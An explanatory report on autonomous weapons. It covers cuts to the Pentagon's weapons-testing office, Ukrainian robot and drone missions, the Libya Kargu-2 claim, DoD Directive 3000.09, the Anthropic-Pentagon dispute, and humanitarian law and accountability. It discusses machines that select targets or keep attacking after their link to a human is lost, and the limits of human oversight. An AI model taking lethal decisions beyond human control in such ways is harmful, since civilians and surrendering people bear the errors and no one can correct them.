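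In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to deploy weapons quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memo also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, POGO reports. He estimated the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

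The armed services conduct the tests, and the Pentagon's testing-oversight office provides a second opinion. Former officials told Defense One that cuts to the office's staff might reduce the quality of that opinion but might not affect safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that others said the cuts could speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight. In War on the Rocks, the office's last two directors called for new investment in testing that combines modern tools with human expertise.

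In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Testing*. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented shortcomings.

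Staff who have lost colleagues have an interest in stressing the damage, but they are also the most likely to know which tests they no longer check. GAO's findings cover weapons in general, and the effect on autonomous systems could well be worse because they need specialist testers and new tests after updates. The Department of Defense manual, which this office issued less than six months before the cuts, also makes the office's director responsible for approving exceptions to the rules for programmes on the oversight list. The office now has far fewer people to examine the case for an exception.

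Automated testing could make up for some of the lost staff, and the manual requires as much of it as possible. It would help most with simulations and repeated checks after updates, and much less with judging whether a simulated village resembles a real one or whether a contractor has left out the hard cases. Staff also told GAO they were concerned that the services could avoid some operational tests by buying weapons through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition. In June 2026, the office was still analysing whether it had enough people for its workload.

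## Have machine-only missions already taken place?

In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions with machines and no infantry. Ukraine has made several such attacks since, but in every one described in reasonable detail, people steered the machines remotely and decided when to strike. They were uncrewed missions, or uncrewed phases of missions in which soldiers arrived later. The most autonomous machines are small aerial drones, which can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to their pilot.

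### Lyptsi, December 2024

Sergeant Volodymyr Dehtiarov, spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, announced the attack on television on 20 December. According to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, he said it involved dozens of machines near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, but did not say when it took place. Some were ground robots with machine guns, and others were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from their cameras.

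The public evidence comes almost entirely from the Ukrainian side. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* reports that The Wall Street Journal watched footage provided by Ukraine. Russian FPV drones dived at the ground vehicles, and one vehicle fired back at the Russian line. A spokesperson said people later went in to secure the position and found Russian bodies. Ukraine may not have kept the position. Forbes BiH's *Ukrajinska jedinica koja se sastoji isključivo od robota*, a translation of an article by journalist David Axe, says it was unclear whether the brigade had even tried to keep it.

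The American general Curtis Taylor later called this the "first-ever, all-robot assault", according to The Debrief's *Ukraine Says It Captured a Russian Position Using Only Unmanned Systems* (2026). Only robots crossed the field, but CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that operators controlled them manually from afar.

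### One surrender, two announcements

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its machines. Infantry had already failed to storm the position. According to the operators' account in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance to a dugout. As a second robot approached, two survivors held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. The operators flew a small camera drone to them, and the two men followed it to Ukrainian lines.

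In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that an enemy position had been taken "exclusively by unmanned platforms" for the first time in the war. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) identifies this as the July 2025 surrender, although his statement sounded like it described a new event and 404 Media thought he might mean Lyptsi. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the July assault, described it to Melkozerova for *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution* (2026).

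Zinkevych also said that infantry had waited five kilometres away and then entered the position without firing a shot. Zelensky's claim that the operation took place "without infantry" is therefore fair for the assault but not for the whole capture. The military analyst Ivan Stupak told The Moscow Times that the position was probably small and secondary.

The brigade's video shows the strike, the explosion and the cardboard sign, but not the date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports instead that a ground robot fired a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender, and that 17 Russians came out. The lower number of prisoners has better support, including the brigade's original statement in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025). The Inquirer may have described another incident or combined two.

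The two prisoners survived because a human operator noticed their cardboard sign, understood it and held back the second robot. If the robot had instead been programmed to drive to the dugout and explode, the men would probably have died.

### Holding a crossing, destroying a school

In another claim from summer 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said that one ground robot with a heavy machine gun had held an intersection against Russian attacks for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that drones overhead spotted enemy movement and passed targets to a remote operator. Somebody must also have kept the robot supplied with power and ammunition. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* says that most ground robots last only about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, and that soldiers must go in afterwards to hold captured ground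 or at least change the batteries.

An attack in late February 2026 avoided this problem because its aim was to destroy a building. Russian troops in the city of Kupiansk had stored ammunition in a school and hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach of the Khartiia Corps told reporters that his unit sent robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired rockets to drive the Russians from the windows, and two others exploded in or near the building, which collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. The operators controlled the robots through radio relays from a city far from the front.

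If Kopach's account is accurate, this is a clearer example of an uncrewed mission than the more famous surrender, because no infantry were needed to complete it. Humans still controlled it. He said that an aerial drone killed the one soldier who crawled out, and a pilot had to decide whether that man was still a legitimate target.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The largest reported attack apparently failed. In early November 2026, Russian sources published footage of FPV drones hitting Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. They counted 28 robots, of which 18 carried pairs of single-shot grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were loaded with explosives. *28 robots for an assault?* (Defence24, 2026) reports that Ukraine's command had not confirmed the action by 6 November. The number of robots, the exact place and the roles of infantry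 and aerial drones were also unconfirmed. One account dated the attack to 28 October, while *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) placed it on or shortly before 30 October.

Russia had an interest in exaggerating the number it destroyed, and Ukraine had little reason to publicise a defeat. The same incentives affect reports of successes, which come from Ukraine itself. Without a count of all attempts, nobody outside the two armies can estimate how often robot assaults work.

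A month before this attack, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been Ukraine's defence minister, set the capture of a Russian position without infantry as a goal for the next twelve months. Zelensky had already announced such a capture, but Fedorov's goal appears to be more specific. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) says that robots and drones should take the position while working together under shared algorithms. Haber.ba's *Ukrajina pokreće “Vojsku robota”* (2026) also describes the goal as a first joint operation of machines linked by algorithms.

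So the new part would be software coordinating the machines. Fedorov was founding a company to develop such systems and recruiting engineers that day, which gave him a reason to promise a lot. His goal leaves open whether people would still approve each shot, so achieving it might not amount to a machine-only mission.

### Mostly supply runs

Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Top 25,000 Missions a Month* lists defence ministry counts that add up to 24,543 for January to March, so he may have used an incomplete count or slightly different dates. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August.

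Most of these missions are for supply or evacuation. UNITED24 Media gives no exact breakdown, but it reports dozens of assaults by robots with gun turrets. Even 100 such assaults would be less than 0.1% of the 111,377 missions from January to August. Missions by robots that lay mines or blow themselves up would add to the combat share.

Another ministry figure suggests that this share is small. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report, says that in June the ministry had counted more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions that year. Its count of all missions through the end of May was about the same. The ministry counted 9,072 missions of every kind in March, so Deccan Herald is almost certainly mistaken in describing more than 9,000 missions that month as armed.

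Small Wars Journal estimates that robots handle about 80 percent of Ukraine's front-line logistics, which probably saves many lives. But Zelensky overstated the benefit when he said that lives were saved more than 22,000 times, since many soldiers would have returned unharmed from the same trips.

### The last kilometre

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone needs a working video link until impact. The link often fails near the target, where jamming is strongest and trees or buildings may block the signal as the drone descends. Automatic final guidance addresses this by having the drone steer itself for the last part of the attack.

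The pilot flies the drone towards the target as usual, finds it on the screen and locks on. Software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone towards it. The software uses the drone's own camera and processor, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* says such systems fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres. Some can also recognise objects by type. CSIS gives an average recognition range of about one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions.

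CSIS reported that this guidance raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that a target needed one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a unit would need about eight drones on average to get one hit at a 12 percent success rate, and between one and two at 75 percent. CSIS summarized the gain as success becoming three to four times as likely, which is lower than most of the range its figures imply. A rise from 10 to 70 percent, for example, would be a sevenfold gain.

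These figures are estimates from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Pilots may also have used the guided drones against easier targets, such as vehicles in the open. CSIS notes that precision was not very high, because Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, since the software removes a common cause of failure, but the size is uncertain.

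Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a drone developer warns that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so people have to double-check the targets it locks onto. CEPA adds that simpler drones, steered through a fibre-optic cable, still dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for better AI.

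Ground robots are further behind. Homeland Security News Wire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, from May 2026, says most are still remotely operated, with autonomy limited to jobs such as highlighting enemy positions. In February 2026, John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told reporters that Ukraine had experimented with autonomous driving but that he didn't think it was reliable yet. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal claims that heavy drones drop robots behind Russian lines and that the robots then move towards their targets autonomously. That would be a notable advance if true, but the site offers no evidence that the robots moved without a human steering them.

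In 2025, CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, because the systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. Final guidance fits that conclusion, since a person picks the target and the drone works out how to reach it.

If the link fails just after the lock, there is still a short period when nobody can change the outcome. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time a civilian could walk up to the vehicle, and the pilot could neither see this nor call off the strike. From 100 metres, the drone arrives in less than four seconds. A longer lock-on range therefore protects the attack better against jamming but leaves more time for the situation to change after the pilot's decision.

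CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that looking only at the drone misses part of the change, and that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should also count as a weapon. This matters for Ukraine, which increasingly requires its drones to feed data into a shared picture of the battlefield. A pilot could fully control a drone throughout its flight and still be attacking a target that software had selected.

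### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that machines have hunted people by themselves comes from a report that the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya published in March 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine. The report described fighting around Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of the Government of National Accord drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

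The panel's report added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel never quite said that a robot had killed people on its own initiative, though many news stories read the report that way. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys. "Remotely engaged" could mean that operators controlled the attack, and a weapon programmed to attack without a link may not have been used that way that day. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode.

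STM, the manufacturer, had advertised both manual and autonomous modes. After the report drew attention, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing that refutes him. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was there, but only the drone's logs or a witness from the unit that launched it could show which mode it was in.

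An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven. Harpy could already select radars as targets after launch, so this would not have been the first time a weapon chose its own target. The important change would have been a machine picking out trucks or people, which are much easier than radars to confuse with things it shouldn't attack.

| Case | Own soldiers at the scene? | What people decided after launch | Basis of the claim |
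|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unclear for the strikes in question | Unknown | UN panel, which did not establish the mode used |
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Only after the assault, according to the brigade | Steering and firing | Ukrainian footage and statements; CSIS on remote control |
| Surrender in July 2025, announced again in April 2026 | Only after the assault | Steering, striking and accepting the surrender | Brigade's video and its commander |
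| Intersection held for 45 days, summer 2025 | None reported at the gun | Firing | Statement by the army corps |
| School in Kupiansk, February 2026 | None reported | Steering, firing and exploding the charges | Unit commander |
| 28 robots near Lyman, October 2026 | Unclear | Probably steering and firing | Russian footage, unconfirmed by Ukraine |
| FPV drones with final guidance | Usually none at the target | The target, before the drone flies on alone | Interviews by CSIS |

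One test of a machine-only mission is whether the machines would have carried on if the people responsible had been asleep. None of the Ukrainian ground attacks with a known method of control would pass, though the guided drones would pass for their last few seconds of flight.

### Too few soldiers, too much jamming

Ukraine runs some missions without soldiers on the scene mostly because it has too few soldiers. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of the troops they should have, and some have 30 percent, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. Around Lyptsi in 2024, about 2,000 Ukrainians faced 6,000 Russians. Drones have also made any movement near the front so dangerous that sending a soldier with a box of ammunition may cost more than sending a robot that sells for $10,000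 to $30,000.

Jamming affects the other half of the definition, which is who makes the decisions. A robot that depends on a radio link stops being useful when the link fails, so a side whose robots can work without one gains an advantage. This gives even an army with plenty of soldiers a reason to let machines decide more.

But militaries can counter jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact, though it limits a robot's range, and explosions or rough ground can cut it. *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of Axe's article, says that Ukraine is trying to fit each vehicle with several backup control systems. If these backups work well enough, commanders may have little reason to trust software with more than the final approach.

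The shortage of people, like jamming, could eventually lead to more autonomy, because remote control moves soldiers out of danger without reducing the work much. Ground robots need constant attention from their operators, who also have to coordinate with the pilots of the drones overhead. If each of the 28 robots near Lyman had its own operator, the attack needed about as many people as a platoon. Ukraine wants one operator to manage a group of machines, according to Defense One, and that will require software to do more of the steering.

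The desire for publicity has probably affected which attacks people hear about. Zelensky's video appeared just before meetings with European leaders, when Ukraine wanted to sell its systems abroad. That may explain why a capture from the previous summer became news in April, though it doesn't explain 25,000 missions a month.

### Combat in place of tests

Ukraine still takes some of the steps that would build trust in robots gradually. Its 115th Mechanised Brigade tried an armed robot on a training range before using it to support soldiers clearing the village of Novoplatonivka, according to Jauns.lv's *Kājnieku vietā kaujā dodas roboti* (2026). The defence ministry approved 60 models of ground robot in 2025 and another 50 by June 2026. Ukraine also uses robots far more for carrying than for shooting, as a cautious army would at first. Senior commanders initially doubted ground robots, partly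 because there were too few skilled operators, but several brigades changed their minds by trying the machines in different conditions.

The later steps came in a different order from the American plan, in which soldiers and robots fight side by side before machines go in alone. The Khartiia Brigade sent an all-machine force at Lyptsi in 2024, while in April 2026 the ministry was still working to link robots with its infantry assault units. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) treats Lyptsi as an early experiment and describes the more recent fighting, Operation Vivaldi, as robots teamed with people and conventional weapons. The 3rd Army Corps says it recovered 277 square kilometres in that operation.

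This reversal makes some sense, because remote-controlled robots may be easier to use without soldiers than alongside them. At Fort Moore, the hardest part of a mixed attack was controlling the gaps between drones, robots and soldiers. An assault without infantry removes that problem, because there are no friendly soldiers for the operators to hit.

Training seems too short for soldiers to develop calibrated trust. CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. In that time they can learn to lock on to a vehicle, but probably not which puddles and trees will cause the software to make mistakes. Russia also learns largely through use. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) says it tests available AI tools in combat and then expands the ones that work.

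Combat provides conditions that no test range can, above all an enemy trying hard to make the machines fail. Failure also does relatively little harm when a robot gets stuck with nobody aboard, so a brigade can lose it, change something and try again. Attacks on the wrong target are harder to learn from. Drones leave the least evidence during the part of the flight when they have the most control, because a drone that has lost its link no longer sends video. Unless another drone is watching, its unit may never find out whether it hit the gun or the tractor beside it.

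Ukraine has started to build a useful record. By 19 October 2026, its DELTA battlefield software had logged nearly 168,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots, and companies already train their models on combat footage. But the published figures only count missions. They don't show how many robots reached their destination, how often an operator had to rescue one, or what the software would have done without an operator.

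## Who may authorise a machine-only mission, and who answers for it?

American policy lets commanders use machines that choose and attack targets by themselves if senior officials have approved the weapon or it is exempt. It does not require a person to approve each strike, although many people believe it does. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

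### Judgment without a person in the loop

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

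By this test, a Ukrainian drone that steers itself over the last kilometre is semi-autonomous, because a pilot has chosen the vehicle it will hit. Harpy is autonomous, because it attacks any radar whose signal matches one in its memory. The trench at the edge of the wood is a harder case. Robots with orders to shoot any armed person there would be attacking a class of targets, but a commander could claim that the soldiers a drone saw in the trench that morning are a specific group. The claim would be weak if the robots had to work out who belonged to the group, since some soldiers may have left and others arrived. The classification matters because semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review.

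Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for lawmakers updated in March 2026, explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, and even for different functions of the same weapon. A commander who studied the trench, drew a boundary, set a time limit and ordered the launch might therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approved any individual shot.

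Officials help to sustain the misunderstanding when they describe current practice. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Even if that is accurate, the department could change the practice without changing the directive.

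Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for copying the phrase about human judgment from the directive's 2012 version without clarifying it. The phrase's flexibility is useful, since a gun that defends a ship from missiles needs different supervision from a robot in a trench. But it gives an investigator very little to measure a commander's conduct against. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive applies only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

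### Which weapons need approval?

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The table applies the 2023 rules to examples.

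| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robot whose operator picks every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx on a crewed ship, with the crew supervising | No | It defends people aboard against incoming objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | No | It defends a vehicle against objects |
| Machine that disables enemy equipment without physical or lethal force | No | It cannot kill |
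| Harpy-type weapon that hunts for radars | Yes | It attacks, and is not a local defence |
| Trench robots that choose whom to shoot | Yes | They select people |

No exemption from senior review covers an autonomous weapon that applies lethal force to people it has selected. The machine guns that soldiers aimed by remote control at Fort Moore needed no senior review, but they would need one if developers gave the robots software to pick their own targets. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving the trench robots from open fields to a village would probably count as a substantial change, while an ordinary software update might not. The directive leaves that judgement to officials.

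Before a weapon enters service, the three officials must verify that lawyers have reviewed it, that trained operators can understand it and switch its functions on and off, and that testers have tried it in realistic conditions against possible enemy actions. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A robot whose radio link has failed can't get that input, so it would have to stop. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, and they must test later changes for damage to its safety features.

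The directive doesn't set a tolerable failure rate. It requires testing to a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended attack, and it defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the officials who approve a weapon could have a numerical threshold to consider, but they could also approve it without one.

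In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The law of war and the directive's separate testing requirements still apply. Congress does not have to consent to a waiver, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the department must now notify Congress when it issues one and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

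All these approvals are for a type of weapon, not a mission. The operational commander decides whether to attack a particular trench, and must use the weapon as its testing and approval allow and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A machine-only mission is therefore lawful only if officials in Washington have already judged the robots fit for that kind of attack and the commander judges that the planned attack is of that kind.

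### The update ordered in 2026

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

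The memorandum does not specify how the rules on weapons should change. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A strict reading would rule out sending robots where no radio link can reach them, while under a looser one it would be enough to correct the software after the robots return. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal commentary, says updating the rules could radically change American policy.

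CSIS wants the new version to cover targeting software too. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets probably escapes senior review, even if it influences thousands of strikes. Congress may also legislate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee backed rules for autonomous weapons in its draft defence bill, while the House committee's less detailed text would have the Pentagon update the directive itself. It was uncertain whether the rules would pass.

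In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated slow adoption as a bigger danger than imperfect AI. He told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services within 180 days, which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions. The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in force.

In April the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, reports that it describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the document, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Such doctrine describes how forces expect to fight and cannot approve a weapon, so the 2023 review still applies to any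 weapon built to fit it.

Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Led by a four-star officer, it is to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its organisers were still working to establish it two months later. A four-star officer with a budget for autonomy would be a strong advocate in any senior review, but the 2023 directive gives that officer no vote.

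### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" terms led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using in Maven. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that frontier models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

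The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, but that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow. The disagreement still mattered, because "any lawful use" includes fully autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 permits, and a statement about present intentions does not bind the next secretary of defense. The Pentagon also had some reason to worry, since a commander can't plan around a tool if a company may object to the plan halfway through a war.

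On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply-chain risk". The label is meant to keep out suppliers that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law. Both rulings were interim, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

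The June memorandum gave the government a way to act against such companies without the label. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its AI policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or stop troops from using it. This addresses the fear that a supplier could cut off access, but not Amodei's point about reliability, which only tests of the kind the directive requires could settle.

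Congress has left most of this to the executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists duties to notify and report, including one to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Lawmakers might therefore see a new version before the public does.

### The law at the trench

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest statement of these rules is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The duties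 fall on people and states, so a commander who launches robots must be confident that the attack as a whole will comply with the law.

The platoon's commander could do much to distinguish fighters from civilians before the launch. If drones watched the trench for two days and saw only uniformed soldiers, the robots would face fewer difficult choices. They would still meet people whom the law protects, such as a medic, a wounded man or a farmer sheltering from the shelling. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt but doesn't define doubt as a percentage, so somebody has to choose one for the software. If the robots were exactly 95 percent sure each time they fired, and that confidence was accurate, about one in 20 of the people they shot would not be a lawful target.

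The rule on proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A robot might be able to count the people in a cellar, but the military value of a trench depends on the rest of the battle. A trench that matters a great deal at dawn, when a battalion needs to pass a nearby wood, may be worth almost nothing by noon if the battalion has gone another way. A cautious commander could avoid relying on the robots for this judgement by ordering them to stop if they detect any civilian. The robots would then abandon some lawful attacks, and the order would protect only the civilians they recognised.

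Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. This is probably the hardest duty to meet in a machine-only mission, because the people who understand what has changed may be unable to reach the robots. Suppose the last drone pass was ten minutes before launch and the mission lasts 40 minutes. By the end, the images of the wood from that pass are 50 minutes old. If a family walks in 20 minutes after launch, the commander may see them through a second drone but be unable to stop the robots because of jamming. The directive's rule about time and area wouldn't help, since the robots would still be inside both limits. A ten-minute mission would be much easier to defend, as would one with a way to recall the robots, where that is feasible.

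The protocol also protects anyone who clearly shows that they intend to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The two Russians with the cardboard sign in July 2025 lived because an operator understood it. People surrender in many ways, such as raising their hands, waving a shirt, dropping a rifle or shouting, and the law doesn't let an attacker accept only the gestures that its software can recognise. Attackers could use loudspeakers to tell defenders how to surrender to the robots, which would help, but someone who had not heard the message would be just as protected.

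Robots have an advantage here because they can wait before firing and risk only themselves, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A commander could order the robots to hold fire whenever a person's hands looked empty. Some defenders would exploit this by pretending to surrender, which is a war crime if they do it to kill or capture, and the attackers would lose robots. Those losses might be acceptable when there are no people behind the machines, but would be harder to accept if the robots were also protecting a platoon.

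### Could anyone fairly be blamed?

If robots shot a man who was surrendering, someone should answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could justly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He started from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

It is hard to hold the programmers responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, and if its later choices depend on what it has learned since they handed it over. The commander ordered the attack, but the more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less that order determines whom it kills. It would be unfair to blame the commander for a choice he or she could neither control nor predict. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense, because it can't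 suffer. Sparrow compared the problem to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to make their own choices but not enough to bear full responsibility for them. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The usual reply is that commanders answer for the decision to deploy. An artillery officer cannot predict where each shell will land either, but knows roughly how widely they scatter and may not fire them next to a hospital. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility for subordinates' actions, and that the people who set the conditions for a weapon's use can bear their share of it. Sparrow had anticipated the comparison with artillery and answered that an autonomous weapon, unlike a stray shell, has chosen its target.

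The dispute depends largely on what the commander could have known. Suppose tests support an estimate of one unlawful killing per 1,000 missions, and a commander orders 200 missions. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such killing is about 18 percent. The commander cannot foresee which mission will go wrong, but has knowingly accepted that risk and can fairly be asked to justify it. If nobody has measured the rate, or the enemy has found a trick that makes the test results worthless, Sparrow's objection is much stronger. It then becomes a reason to blame whoever sent an untested weapon, because people control that decision.

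Even when someone is answerable, the outcome may fall short of what victims expect. Criminal convictions usually require intent or something close to it, so a commander who relied honestly on a mistaken test report would probably not go to prison. The testers, the lawyers and the three senior officials who approved the robots could each point to someone else's signature. Staff of the Pentagon's testing office told auditors that shortcomings might now go undocumented, which would make responsibility even harder to assign because nobody could show later who knew about them. Requiring one named officer to sign for the particular task and conditions would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

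Keeping a person in the loop does not by itself settle who is responsible. In the Israeli officers' account of Lavender, a person approved each name, sometimes after 20 seconds. It would be easy to hold that person formally responsible for a wrong name, but most of the responsibility would seem to lie with whoever accepted the error rate and set the pace.

### Command instead of control

Many governments and campaigners have described the human role they want as "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this phrase suits machines with little autonomy and encourages people to micromanage them, and proposes "meaningful human command" instead. The paper draws on Australian doctrine, in which control concerns carrying out particular activities, while command combines responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability.

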